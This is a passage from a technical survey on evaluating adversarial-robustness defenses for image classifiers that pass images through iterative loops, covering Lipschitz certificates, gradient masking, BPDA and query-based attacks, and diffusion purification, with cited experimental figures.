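| None, input (1, 0) | 0.1 | 1.005 | 0.0995 | 0.0995 |
| 50 passes toward the line | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.0995 |

Uniform contraction divides the margin and the bound by the same number, so the certificate does not change. A contraction factor can therefore be evidence of robustness only when compared with the remaining margins. The loop that pulls toward the line leaves the image and its margin in place but removes a direction that the classifier relied on, so the certificate grows tenfold. The product bound does not reflect this gain because the loop's largest singular value is 1, so an evaluator has to bound the slope of the loop and classifier together.

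For loops with attractors, the certified distance also depends on the radius of the ball over which the slope is measured. The steepest slope of the two-attractor flow over all inputs is 22,026, which certifies a distance of only 0.000045 for the input 0.02. In a ball of radius 0.0196 around that input, which stops just short of the decision boundary at zero, the steepest slope is about 32. The margin divided by 32 is 0.031, which is more than the radius, so the certificate covers the full 0.0196 out of a true distance of 0.02. It helps to compute the bound for several radii and keep the largest.

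Bounds of this kind are hard to compute for networks. Jordan and Dimakis prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can approximate the Lipschitz constant of every network with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs), even to within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the network's size. Faster methods give valid but loose upper bounds. On the network for handwritten 1s and 7s, the bound from a linear-programming relaxation was 39% too high, and the bound from multiplying the norms of the layers, with a correction for the per-pixel limit, was 213% too high. The second error cuts the certified distance to about a third of what the exact constant would give. On the synthetic data, the same two methods gave bounds that were 362% and 997% too high. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) gives an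 algorithm that finds guaranteed upper and lower limits on a maximum by repeatedly splitting the region into smaller boxes. Each split of a box in $n$ dimensions produces $2^n$ new ones, so the algorithm is not feasible for a whole image.

### Monotone equilibrium models

Some loops come with a bound by design. A monotone equilibrium model finds a state $z = \sigma(Wz + Ux + b)$, where $\sigma$ applies a function with slope between 0 and 1 to each entry. Its weights satisfy $v\cdot(I-W)v \ge m\|v\|^2$ for every vector $v$ and some fixed $m > 0$. Let $\Delta x$ be the difference between two images and $\Delta z$ the difference between their fixed points. The limit on the slope of $\sigma$ gives

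$$\|\Delta z\|^2 \le \Delta z\cdot(W\Delta z + U\Delta x), \quad\text{so}\quad m\|\Delta z\|^2 \le \Delta z\cdot(I-W)\Delta z \le \|\Delta z\|\,\|U\|\,\|\Delta x\| .$$

The fixed point therefore moves at most $\|U\|/m$ times as far as the image, whatever the number of solver steps. The condition can hold even when the pass does not contract. For example, in the scalar case with $W = -5$ and $U = 1$, the constant $m$ is 6 and the fixed point for $x = 1$ is $1/6$. Repeating the plain pass with a ReLU from zero alternates between 1 and 0, but moving a fifth of the way to the pass's output at each step converges to $1/6$.

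If a linear layer with weight vector $w$ computes the margin from $z$, the certified Euclidean distance is $M m/(\|w\|\|U\|)$. The cancellation also applies here, because halving $U$ and doubling $w$ leaves the certificate unchanged. *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (2021) describes a global Lipschitz bound of this kind as the only tool then available for certifying equilibrium models.

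Comparing such a certificate with 8/255 requires two adjustments. A Euclidean certificate covers a per-pixel limit only if its radius is at least $\sqrt{n}$ times that limit, which is 1.74 for 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The proof also applies only to the exact fixed point, so if the solver can stop up to $\tau$ away from it on any image, the margin must exceed $\|w\|(\|U\|\|\delta\|/m + 2\tau)$.

### The contractive neural ODE

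The neural differential equations in *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* are trained with a contraction penalty but have no certificate. The experiments compare ordinary and contractive versions of the same design, each trained from ten random initializations. Both versions had the same accuracy on unaltered images, 98% on MNIST and 88% on Fashion-MNIST. The table gives average accuracy under white-box PGD.

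| Dataset and model | Limit 0.01 | Limit 0.02 | Limit 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 91% | 63% | 36% |
| MNIST, contractive | 95% | 86% | 66% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 62% | 29% | 11% |
| Fashion-MNIST, contractive | 71% | 47% | 26% |

The gains are large compared with the variation between runs, but the limits are small. Mądry and colleagues attacked MNIST networks at 0.3.

Contraction of the flow probably does not explain the gains. The penalty targets a contraction rate of 2 over a running time of 0.1, which by the paper's definition shrinks distances to $e^{-0.2}$, or 82%, of their original size. The matrix inequality behind the penalty bounds the squared distance, so it guarantees only shrinkage to 90%. The inequality also requires every diagonal weight to be below −10, which the penalty encourages but does not enforce. Raising the target rate from 0.1 to 15 would lower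 the shrinkage factor in the definition from 0.99 to 0.22, yet average accuracy hardly changed over that range, even under FGSM. The penalty may instead have changed the classifier's margins or the directions it relies on. A robustness certificate would require measured norms for the first and last layers as well as the flow.

In the paper's transfer test for gradient masking, attacking the contractive network directly did more damage than using adversarial images made on an ordinary network. The flow contracts only mildly, so it was already unlikely to shrink the gradient enough to make it useless. The test is also weak because perturbations tailored to an ordinary network may exploit directions that the contractive network ignores. Transferring images between contractive networks trained from different initializations would have been a harder test.

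The Feature Scatter results in Gomes's study show that such a comparison can prove little. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, PGD lowered the defense's accuracy to 61.5% and SPSA, which doesn't use backpropagation, lowered it to 66%, so the direct attack was again stronger. But AutoAttack lowered it to 39% at half that limit.

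## Attacks and tests that do not depend on the loop's own gradient

Deep inside a basin, a loop's gradient can match finite differences to many digits and still be useless to an attacker, so an evaluator needs other evidence. The evaluator can compare attack results, looking for patterns that would be impossible if the attacks worked, and can run attacks that find their direction without differentiating the loop.

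### Results that a working attack could not produce

The simplest test removes the perturbation limit. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a limit of 1 lets the attacker turn any image into any other, so a working attack must bring accuracy down to 0%. A limit of 0.5 is almost as informative, because it lets the attacker turn any image uniformly grey. In a balanced ten-class set, accuracy should then be at most 10%, because the defense assigns the grey image to one class and only 10% of the images belong to that class.

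Defense-GAN's original evaluation failed this test, as Athalye and colleagues noted. Its white-box attack backpropagated through the unrolled descent loop with no limit on distortion, yet it fooled the most vulnerable model on only 30% of images and the strongest on fewer than 5%.

A defense can pass the unlimited-attack test even if its gradient is useless. When PGD starts from a random point within a very large limit, the image is noise before the first gradient step, and accuracy collapses. The attack should therefore start from the clean image. Even then, a successful attack shows only that the gradient is useful far from the image. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, studied a classifier that combines predictions from several of its layers on noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. Unlimited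 attacks on it drew recognisable features of the target class, such as those of a cat, which suggested that gradient masking was not a concern. But at a limit of 8/255, an attack adapted to the defense cut its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 62% to 11%.

Accuracy should also fall as the perturbation limit rises. Räber and colleagues ran 400 steps of PGD against ImageNet classifiers that first compress and decompress the picture. With Hyperprior, a neural network trained for image compression, accuracy was 79.06% at a limit of 2/255 and 77.84% at 16/255. With a single pass of JPEG, it was 1.44% and 0.02% at the same limits. They then replaced Hyperprior's gradient with a random vector, and accuracy at 16/255 was 76.58%. The computed gradient was no more useful to the attack than a random one. This control takes a few lines of code and works for any loop.

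A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so black-box attacks should never do better. For thermometer encoding, which replaces each colour value with a string of bits, the defense's own white-box attack left 80% accuracy on an adversarially trained model, while images transferred from another model left 67%. The Square attack exposed the unconverged equilibrium model in the same way. RobustBench now flags a model if Square leaves lower accuracy than the gradient attacks do. A model without the flag may still mask its gradients, because black-box attacks are weak and may fail too.

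An attack with many small steps should do at least as well as one with a single large step. If the single step works better, the longer attack has probably become stuck at a local maximum of the loss. But if every gradient entry is zero, both attacks return the starting image, and the comparison is uninformative.

Finally, Athalye and colleagues suggest a random search of 100,000 or more points within the limit, which should not find adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. If the random search also finds none, that is only weak evidence of robustness in high dimensions. In the earlier example of a two-attractor loop on 3,072 colour values, random changes practically never reach the boundary, although it lies well within the limit.

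### Indicators inside the attack run

The comparisons above use only final accuracies. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) also examines the attack while it runs. It defines six automatic checks and pairs each with a remedy. The last column of the table shows how they apply to contracting loops.

| The check raises an alarm if | Remedy | On a contracting loop |
|---|---|---|
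| The gradient is exactly zero, or computing it returns an error | BPDA | Misses a gradient of 0.000014 |
| The loss varies by 10% or more, on average, among 100 points within 0.001 of the image | Average the gradient over random draws | Silent inside a basin, where the loss is flat |
| The attack found an adversarial image but returned a later one that is not | Keep the best image | Useful if steps jump back and forth over a narrow ridge |
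| The best loss is still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | More steps or larger ones | Silent if the loss never moved |
| The image fools a substitute model but not the defense | A closer substitute | Likely if the loop removes the direction the substitute relies on |
| An unlimited attack fails on any of ten images | A different loss | The most likely to raise an alarm |

The third check is for flaws in the attack software. When Pintor and colleagues wrote their paper, the PGD code in the four most-used Python attack libraries returned the last image of the run even if an earlier one had succeeded.

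One of their cases closely resembles a contracting loop, although the defense is a detector. Its evaluation used PGD without normalising the gradient. Because the gradients were very small, the attack barely changed the input, and accuracy stayed at 77%. Normalising the gradient and taking 100 steps instead of 50 reduced accuracy to 1%.

The unlimited attack raises alarms very easily. Pintor and colleagues ran two versions of PGD with adaptive step sizes on six published robust models, and it raised an alarm for all six, on two to ten of the ten images. They call all these evaluations unreliable. That seems too strong, because at least one of the models comes from a variant of adversarial training, the one empirical approach that later attacks have not overturned. A failure at unlimited distance shows that the attack can get stuck, but not how much it overstates accuracy at 8/255. Pintor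 and colleagues also warn against the opposite error of treating a model as proven robust because none of their six indicators raises an alarm.

### Planting an adversarial example

The tests described so far look for signs that an attack has failed. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, instead modify the defense so that an adversarial example certainly exists near each image, then check whether the attack finds it.

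For a test image $x$ and limit $\epsilon$, the procedure draws random points well inside the limit and others on its edge. It runs them through the defense up to the last layer, then replaces that layer with a new linear one, trained to give the inner points one label and the edge points another. If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, every edge point is an adversarial example for $x$. If it can't, the procedure skips the image. The procedure also rescales the new layer's weights to give scores of the same size as the original's, so that an attack that fails on very large or very small scores still fails here.

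The original attack then runs on the modified classifier, and its score is the share of images on which it succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%. They also measure how often random search succeeds with about as many guesses as the attack has steps, because a task that random search can solve doesn't test the attack. They recommend starting with the hardest version of the task, easing it until the attack almost always succeeds, and then checking that random search does much worse.

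Of 13 published evaluations, 11 scored below the test's threshold. One had reported 60.15% robust accuracy for a defense that nobody had yet broken, but its attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. The evaluation code had let the network's batch-normalisation statistics change during the attack. Holding them constant and increasing the PGD steps from 20 to 75 raised the score to 100% and reduced the defense's accuracy to 1% or less. The evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere scored 60% on the same test, according to Zhang and colleagues.

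Two flawed evaluations passed the test. One used a sound attack but aimed it away from the predicted label instead of the true one, so it corrected the classifier's mistake on some misclassified images. The test can't detect this flaw because the modified classifier is always right at the start. In the other evaluation, the task was too easy, and random search succeeded more than 75% of the time. Conversely, four of the improved attacks that broke a defense still scored below the passing mark. A low score is therefore a reason to look for a stronger attack, whatever the defense's accuracy under the current one.

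The procedure can also fail on a loop with attractors, because the inner points and the edge points may all lie in one basin, as they would in the example with 3,072 colour values. In single precision, the flow then takes them all to the same final state, so no linear layer can separate them and the procedure skips the image. The skipped images are the ones on which masking is most severe. An evaluator who applies the procedure to a looping defense should report how many images it skipped and use decision-based attacks, described below, on those.

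### Replacing the loop's derivative

The simplest substitute that BPDA can use for the loop's derivative is the identity. If $g$ is the loop, $f$ the classifier's loss, and $g(x) \approx x$, this gives

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla f(z)\big|_{z = g(x)} .$$

The attacker computes the purified image, takes the classifier's gradient there, and applies it to the original image. This update leaves out the loop's Jacobian, so the loop cannot shrink the gradient.

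The forward pass must still run the real defense. Athalye and colleagues found that using the simple map in both the forward and backward passes made the attack much weaker against thermometer encoding and ineffective against PixelDefend. They also note that BPDA needs more steps than an attack using the exact gradient, because each step is slightly wrong.

PixelDefend's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46% at a perturbation limit of 0.031 with an ordinarily trained classifier. BPDA with the identity lowered this to 9%. Athalye and colleagues used a successor of the original generative model because its trained weights were available, so the defense they attacked differed slightly from the published one. They also put PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier and found that it added no robustness.

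### Searching among images that the loop leaves alone

The second way to avoid the loop's gradient is to change the variable that the attacker optimises. Suppose a differentiable function $h$ produces only images that the loop returns unchanged, so $g(h(z)) = h(z)$ for every $z$. The attacker sets $x = h(z)$ and searches over $z$. The loop then has no effect on the classifier's input, so the gradient with respect to $z$ passes only through $h$ and the classifier. If the loop is a perfect projection onto a manifold, the attacker is searching for adversarial examples on that manifold.

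Defense-GAN supplies such a function, since its generator $G$ turns a short vector $z$ into an image. Athalye and colleagues minimised

$$\|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(G(z)) ,$$

where $\ell$ is low when the classifier makes a mistake and $c$ sets the balance between a close image and a wrong label. They started from the $z$ whose image is closest to $x$ and took 50,000 gradient steps, which took less than a minute per image. On MNIST the attack succeeded every time. Its average distortion was 0.0027 in their normalised Euclidean measure, compared with 0.0019 for the classifier without a defense. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would therefore have 0% accuracy and would only make the attacker's changes about 1.4 times larger.

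The attack failed on the real Defense-GAN because the defense's search does not return the attack's images unchanged, even though they lie exactly on the generator's manifold. The search runs a limited number of descent steps from random starting vectors and often ends at a different image.

The linear generator discussed earlier shows how that can happen. After $K$ steps of size $\alpha$, its descent recovers a fraction $1-(1-\alpha s^2)^K$ of the image along a direction with singular value $s$. After 200 steps, this is over 99.9% if $\alpha s^2 = 0.05$, but only 18% if $\alpha s^2 = 0.001$. If an attacker puts the perturbation along a direction with a small singular value, the descent therefore removes most of it, even though the perturbed image is on the manifold. In a nonlinear generator, the random starts can also lead the search to different local minima.

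Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA on the real defense and reduced its accuracy to 55%, with a normalised distortion of at most 0.0051. The defense's robust accuracy is therefore at most 55%, and part of that comes from errors in the projection, which a stronger search might exploit.

### Choosing between the identity and the true gradient

In the two-attractor flow, the derivative at an input of 0.05 is 0.000016 at time 10, while the identity's derivative is 1. Both are positive, so PGD moves down to the boundary at zero with either one. If the flow runs past about time 48, its derivative falls below the normal range of single precision, and an attack that relies on it can stop moving, but an attack that uses the identity still works.

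The projection toward a line gives the opposite result. Using the identity in the backward pass gives the same wrong gradient, $(0.1, 1)$, as the code that drops the Hessian, so at the input $(1, 0)$ an attack with a Euclidean limit again needs a perturbation of about 10 instead of 1. With a limit of 1.5, an attack that uses the true gradient changes the label. An attack that uses the identity moves the first pixel only from 1 to 0.85, which lowers the margin from 0.1 to 0.085, and further steps do not help because the gradient direction never changes.

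Attractors don't always favour the identity. In the one-dimensional flow it works because the final state always rises with the input. Now add a second pixel that drifts toward the first:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = x_1 - x_1^3, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = x_1 - x_2 ,$$

and let the classifier's margin be the final value of $x_2$. For the input $(0.05, 0.5)$ at time 10, the true gradient is about $(0.018, 0.00005)$, and the identity gives $(0, 1)$. The label depends almost entirely on the sign of the first pixel, which the identity never changes. An attack that follows the identity fails at any realistic limit, while the true gradient succeeds with a change of just over 0.05.

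If the measured Jacobian spectrum shows that the loop keeps some directions and erases the rest, the attack should use the true gradient. If all the singular values are tiny, or if the gradient fails the numerical checks, it is worth first trying the identity in place of the loop's Jacobian, provided the loop's output resembles its input. The two-pixel example shows that this second rule can fail, so running both attacks is safest.

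Evaluators have to combine the attacks' results image by image, as Athalye and colleagues advise. If two attacks each break 40% of the images and the two sets do not overlap, accuracy is 60% under each attack alone, but the defense's robust accuracy is at most 20%.

Räber and colleagues made this comparison on six compression purifiers. The table gives the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier behind each one at 8/255. The U-Net column is for BPDA with a small network trained to imitate the purifier, and the last column is for images made by attacking the classifier alone.

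| Purifier | Clean | True gradient | Identity | U-Net | Classifier only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 78.72% | 3.18% | 0.02% | 27.16% |
| JPEG, one pass | 70.30% | 5.19% | 10.01% | 0.24% | 60.76% |
| ELIC | 60.03% | 9.01% | 27.24% | 4.98% | 57.59% |
| HiFiC | 61.53% | 6.65% | 32.19% | 7.98% | 56.84% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 8.60% | 33.58% | 12.12% | 44.14% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 23.92% | 50.77% | 26.64% | 57.36% |

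The true gradient is useless only for Hyperprior, where the identity approximation works well. For the other purifiers, the true gradient works better than the identity, by a wide margin where the purifier alters the image most. Hyperprior leaves the classifier's clean accuracy near 79%, but CRDR at its low-realism setting cuts it to 46%, so CRDR's output is a poor match for its input. The U-Net attack does well in every row, but it ran for 100 steps while the attacks in the previous two columns ran for 10, so the comparison favours it.

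HiFiC and the high-realism version of CRDR are trained to make reconstructions look like natural photographs by inventing plausible detail where compression has discarded it. Räber and colleagues conclude that realism makes purifiers hard to attack and that gradient masking is not the reason. Their evidence for the first claim is reasonably good. Under a 400-step PGD attack at 4/255, high-realism CRDR kept 19.22% accuracy and low-realism CRDR kept 7.68%. Part of that gap reflects a difference in clean accuracy, but the high-realism version also kept a larger share of its clean accuracy.

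The second claim is less secure. The 23.92% in the table fell to 6.46% when the attack ran for 400 steps instead of 10 on a subset of 5,000 images. At 16/255, the U-Net attack reduced accuracy to 7.98%, compared with 13.93% for the true gradient. When CRDR ran repeatedly, the best attack differentiated through fewer passes than the defense used, as with looped JPEG. Räber and colleagues also found that the loss surface around attacked images was about six times as rough with CRDR as without it. Realism did not make the surface rougher, which supports their view that realism adds no masking, but some masking was already present. Placing CRDR in front of 11 adversarially trained classifiers lowered the accuracy of all of them, both on clean images and under attack.

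### Attacking the model behind the loop

Some looping defenses are built on a classifier that is already robust. An attacker can then craft adversarial images against the classifier alone and submit them to the full defense.

Kang and Ding (2021), in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, propose SODEF, a neural differential equation that can be attached to the final layer of any network. Training pushes the network's features close to stable equilibrium points, which are attractors of the flow. Kang and Ding argue that a slightly perturbed input then converges to the same solution as the clean one. This holds as long as the perturbed features stay in the same basin of attraction, but an attack on the classifier in front of the flow, which computes those features, can move them a long way.

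*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) re-examined SODEF along with other defenses that do extra computation at test time. The figures below are from tests that used a large adversarially robust network as the base.

| Model and attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Underlying network without SODEF | 66.56% |
| With SODEF, AutoAttack, as claimed | 71.28% |
| With SODEF, images transferred from the underlying network | 65.02% |
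| With SODEF, the worse of transfer and AutoAttack on each image | 64.20% |

The transferred images came from PGD with adaptive steps and three different losses. They were computed without the differential equation, yet they did more damage than AutoAttack had done to the complete defense, turning an apparent gain of 4.7 points into a loss of 2.4. AutoAttack includes a black-box attack, Square, but that had not been enough to reveal the problem. The re-evaluation does not isolate the cause. One plausible explanation is the flat response of an attractor, which would leave both PGD and Square without a signal to follow.

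The same idea works when only one component interferes with gradient-based attacks. Ensemble Everything Everywhere combines its layers' predictions with an unusual ranking step. Zhang and colleagues replaced that step with a plain average, attacked the smoother model, and tested the resulting images on the real defense. On CIFAR-10, the defense's accuracy was 61.8% under AutoAttack and 54.0% under 500 steps of PGD. Transfer from the averaged model lowered it to 32.6%. Averaging gradients over the defense's randomness lowered it further to 27.5%, and adding more steps, more averaging and a margin loss lowered it to 11.3%. Each figure comes from 100 images and varied by two or three points between runs, so only the larger drops are meaningful.

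The first version of the attack ran in several stages and had a bug: it measured the perturbation limit from the end of the previous stage instead of from the original image, which allowed perturbations ten times too large. In the corrected version, one script saves the adversarial images and a separate one checks them against the original images and the unmodified defense. This check matters for every attack in this section, because they all optimise something other than the defense as deployed.

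### Attacks that only query the defense

A score-based attack, such as the SPSA attack that exposed the stabilised neural ODEs, estimates a useful direction from the class scores. A decision-based attack uses only the predicted label. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented 13 published defenses, almost all of which had already been tested with an attack adapted to them. They report that query attacks can sometimes optimise a loss that is hard to differentiate. They also stress that no single strategy would have broken all 13 defenses, and that the successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers.

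Inside a basin, a score-based attack has the same difficulty as a gradient-based one. In the example with 3,072 colour values, every image the attack tries gets the same score in single precision, so the attack becomes a random search.

A decision-based attack avoids this by starting from an image with a different label. It bisects the line between that image and the original to find a point on the decision boundary, where the label changes. There, small random perturbations flip the label about half the time. The attack adds the perturbations that give one label and subtracts those that give the other to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary. It uses this direction to move closer to the original image, then repeats the process.

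The number of queries needed grows with the number of pixels. If the boundary is flat on the scale of the perturbations, 1,000 queries on a CIFAR-10 image give an estimate whose cosine with the true direction is about 0.41, and 10,000 give about 0.82. With 50 passes per query, 10,000 queries require half a million evaluations of the map per estimate. This is practical for a few dozen images, which is enough to find out whether there is a boundary within 8/255 despite the flat region.

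A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, because the attack may have run out of queries or converged to a distant part of the decision boundary. If the defense is random, the label at a given point varies between queries, so bisection can go wrong unless the evaluator fixes the random draws.

### From symptom to next test

The table assumes that the numerical checks on the gradient have already been run.

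| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stays above 0% with no perturbation limit | Zero or misleading gradient, or steps too small to cross the flat region | Margin loss with normalised steps, then BPDA with the identity |
| Accuracy barely changes as the limit rises | Gradient carries no information | Replace the gradient with a random vector and compare |
| One step does more damage than many | Rough loss surface, or a gradient that is only right on average | More random starts, and gradients averaged over nearby points |
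| Transferred images or Square do more damage than PGD | Masking in the loop or in the loss | Attack the classifier behind the loop and submit the images to the full defense |
| Backpropagating through fewer passes strengthens the attack | Shrinkage or approximation errors that build up over the passes | Try several lengths, and keep the worst result for each image |
| Images fool the substitute but not the defense | The loop removes the direction that the substitute uses | True gradient in double precision, or a substitute trained to imitate the loop |
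| Images on the manifold fool the classifier but not the defense | The projection is inexact and moves them | BPDA through the real projection |
| The planted-example test skips many images | The loop sends all nearby points to the same state | Bisection toward another class, then a decision-based attack |
| The attack rarely finds the planted example, and random search does no better | Attack too weak, or the planted task too hard | Make the task easier, then repair the attack if its score stays low |
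| Every attack fails, and the spectrum shows a few directions near 1 | Possibly a real gain from projection | Search along the surviving directions, and compute a certificate if the design allows one |

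## A full evaluation: diffusion purification

Diffusion purification passes a CIFAR-10 image through about 100 denoising steps before classifying it. If every step multiplied the length of the input gradient by 0.8, the gradient would end up about $10^{-10}$ times its original length. It actually shrinks by a factor of only about four on average over the whole loop. Attacks on this defense have failed mainly because it makes new random draws on each run and because attackers have used approximate gradients to save memory.

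### What the loop does to an image

The defense first adds noise to the image in many small steps,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_t ,$$

where $\epsilon_t$ is random noise and $\alpha_t$ is slightly below 1. It then works backwards. At each denoising step a network $\epsilon_\theta$ estimates the noise in the image, and the step removes a little of that estimate and usually adds a little fresh noise $z_t$:

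$$x_{t-1} = \kappa_t\big(x_t - \gamma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big) + \sigma_t z_t .$$

Here $\kappa_t = 1/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ is just above 1 and $\gamma_t$ is a small positive number. An ordinary classifier then labels the result.

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, tested this defense on two datasets. For CIFAR-10 they used 100 noising and 100 denoising steps in front of a WideResNet-28-10 classifier. Without the purifier, the classifier was correct on 94.8% of their 1,000 test images. For ImageNet they used 150 steps each way, a ResNet-50 and 200 images.

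The purifier moves an attacked image farther from the original instead of restoring it. A PGD attack at 8/255 moved a CIFAR-10 image about 1.1 away from the original in Euclidean distance. Adding noise increased this distance to 9.0, and denoising reduced it only to 3.6, more than three times the distance after the attack. Random perturbations of the same size gave almost the same result. The paper that introduced DiffPure had described the process as recovering clean images from adversarial ones.

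The defense also does not work by making purified images more typical of the dataset as a whole. In a variant that skips the noising stage, more denoising steps raised accuracy under attack from 3.5% to 43.0% but also increased the distance between the purified and clean images, according to a standard measure.

Purification does bring neighbouring images closer together. Liu and Wei made many slightly perturbed copies of one image and purified them all with the same random draws. The copies moved as a group to a new place, and their distance from their centre fell from about 1.0 to 0.24.

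### Where the contraction comes from

The contraction comes from the score, the gradient of the log-density of the data, which points towards more likely images. If the data follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the score is $-\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$. A small step of size $h$ along it gives

$$x \;\to\; x - h\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu),$$

which multiplies a perturbation along the $i$-th principal direction by $1 - h/\sigma_i^2$, where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the data in that direction. As with denoising autoencoders, the shrinkage is strong where the data hardly vary and weak where they vary a lot.

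Liu and Wei simulated this with 3,072 dimensions, of which 40 have a variance of 1 and represent the image manifold. With $h = 0.001$ and a variance of 0.01 in the other directions, each step multiplies perturbations by 0.999 along the manifold and by 0.9 off it. (Their list of settings gives 0.01 as a standard deviation, but that would make the factor −9 and perturbations would grow, so it is presumably the variance.) After 100 steps the factors are 0.905 and 0.00003. A random perturbation has only about a ninth of its length along the manifold, so it shrinks to about 10% of its original size. An attacker's perturbation that lies entirely along the manifold shrinks only to about 90%.

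In a diffusion model, the noise estimate is approximately the score times a negative number. The Jacobian of a denoising step is $\kappa_t(I - \gamma_t J_\epsilon)$, where $J_\epsilon$ is the Jacobian of the noise estimate, so the step shrinks perturbations in directions where the score field converges. Along the manifold, $J_\epsilon$ is close to zero, so the step multiplies perturbations by about $\kappa_t$. The noising stage had multiplied them by $1/\kappa_t$, so the two roughly cancel. The noising stage alone shrinks perturbations by at most 10%, which is too little to matter.

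Measurements on the trained model roughly agree with this. The shrinkage per step was strongest at the start of denoising and weakened as the remaining perturbation turned towards the manifold, although the details differed from the normal-distribution case.

### The compression rate and what it predicts

Liu and Wei define the compression rate of a purifier $f$ for a perturbation $\eta$, with the random draws $\xi$ held fixed, as

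$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{\|f_\xi(x+\eta) - f_\xi(x)\|}{\|\eta\|},$$

and average it over random perturbations of the same size as the attack. A low value means strong compression. Measuring it takes only forward passes, and it is stable. For the standard CIFAR-10 purifier it was 0.231, with almost no variation between random seeds, and it stayed between 0.230 and 0.239 for perturbations from 2/255 to 16/255. Spread over 100 denoising steps, 0.231 is a loss of about 1.5% per step. Single precision handles that easily.

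To predict robust accuracy, they measured how large a perturbation the classifier withstands on each image without the purifier. If the purifier shrinks perturbations to 0.231 of their size, an attack of 8/255 reaches the classifier as about 1.8/255, so the predicted robust accuracy is the share of images on which the classifier withstands a perturbation of that size. They then ran 40 steps of PGD with exact gradients, using the same random draws in the attack and the test. The table covers three versions of the purifier on CIFAR-10. The second skips the noising stage, and DDIM is a denoising method that adds no fresh noise.

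| Purifier | Clean accuracy | Compression rate | Predicted robust accuracy | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.5% | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Denoising only | 87.2% | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| DDIM | 87.5% | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The ranking is right and the largest error is six points. Varying the number of steps in each version between 10 and 150 gave 15 purifiers, whose accuracies lay close to a single curve. This is good evidence that contraction gives the classifier some protection.

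The compression rate, approximately $\|J\|_F/\sqrt n$, is an average over directions, but an attacker does not choose perturbations at random. A purifier that kept 164 of the 3,072 directions at full strength and erased the rest would also have a rate of 0.231, but it would give no protection against a perturbation along those 164. The measured accuracy fell below the prediction for two of the three purifiers, which is consistent with PGD finding directions that shrink less than average. Power iteration with the draws held fixed would show how much less than average a perturbation can shrink.

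The prediction looks worse on ImageNet. Liu and Wei predicted 42.2% for the standard purifier and left testing it to future work. But they report 29.5% for an ImageNet purifier with fixed draws under BPDA, which can overstate robust accuracy but not understate it. The two set-ups may differ, since clean accuracy was 73.6% in one experiment and 68.5% in the other, but that five-point difference is smaller than the difference of about 13 points between the prediction and the result.

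### How much the randomness adds

All of these results are for fixed random draws. In normal use the purifier draws new noise each time, and purified copies of a single image then lie 3.3 from their centre, compared with 0.24 when only the input varies. Liu and Wei estimate that the random draws account for about 170 times as much variance in the output as the attacker's perturbation does, so the gradient for one draw is a poor guide to the next.

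The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several random draws at every PGD step. This estimates the gradient of the average loss, so PGD optimizes the perturbation to work across many draws.

| Dataset and attack | New draws, one per step | New draws, averaged over 15 | Fixed draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD at 8/255 | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
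| ImageNet, BPDA at 4/255 | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

On CIFAR-10, fixing the draws removed 48 points of apparent robustness, which Liu and Wei attribute to gradient masking. This overstates the effect of masking, because averaging alone recovered 12 of those points and a stronger averaged attack would recover more. They had the resources to run the averaged attacks only once and could not run full-gradient PGD on ImageNet.

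They attribute the remaining gap to the angle between perturbations. The cosine was only 0.08 between the perturbations found for two different sets of draws, and 0.17 between an averaged attack and the attack for the draws used in the test. In their model of the region around an image, a perturbation succeeds if its component along the worst direction exceeds a threshold, and its other components hardly matter. At a cosine of 0.17, an attack of 8/255 moves the image only as far along the worst direction as an aligned attack of 1.3/255.

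The model cannot be the whole explanation. On the compression curve, accuracy under an aligned attack of 1.3/255 is close to the clean accuracy of 86%, yet the averaged attack lowered accuracy to 59.3%. Some perturbations must therefore work on many draws without being the worst perturbation for any of them. The model also has no data for cosines between 0.2 and 1.

Averaging over more draws can help only so far. Suppose the gradients for different draws have equal length and a cosine of $c$ with each other. The average of $N$ of them then has a cosine of

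$$\frac{c\sqrt N}{\sqrt{1+(N-1)c}}$$

with the gradient for a new draw. At $c = 0.08$ this is about 0.21 for 15 draws, and it never exceeds $\sqrt c \approx 0.28$. The measured cosines compare finished perturbations, not single gradients, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that no amount of averaging would reproduce the attack with fixed draws.

Whether the attack with fixed draws is a fair test depends on what the attacker knows. Let $C(x',\xi)$ be 1 if the defense with draws $\xi$ classifies the altered image $x'$ correctly and 0 if not. Then

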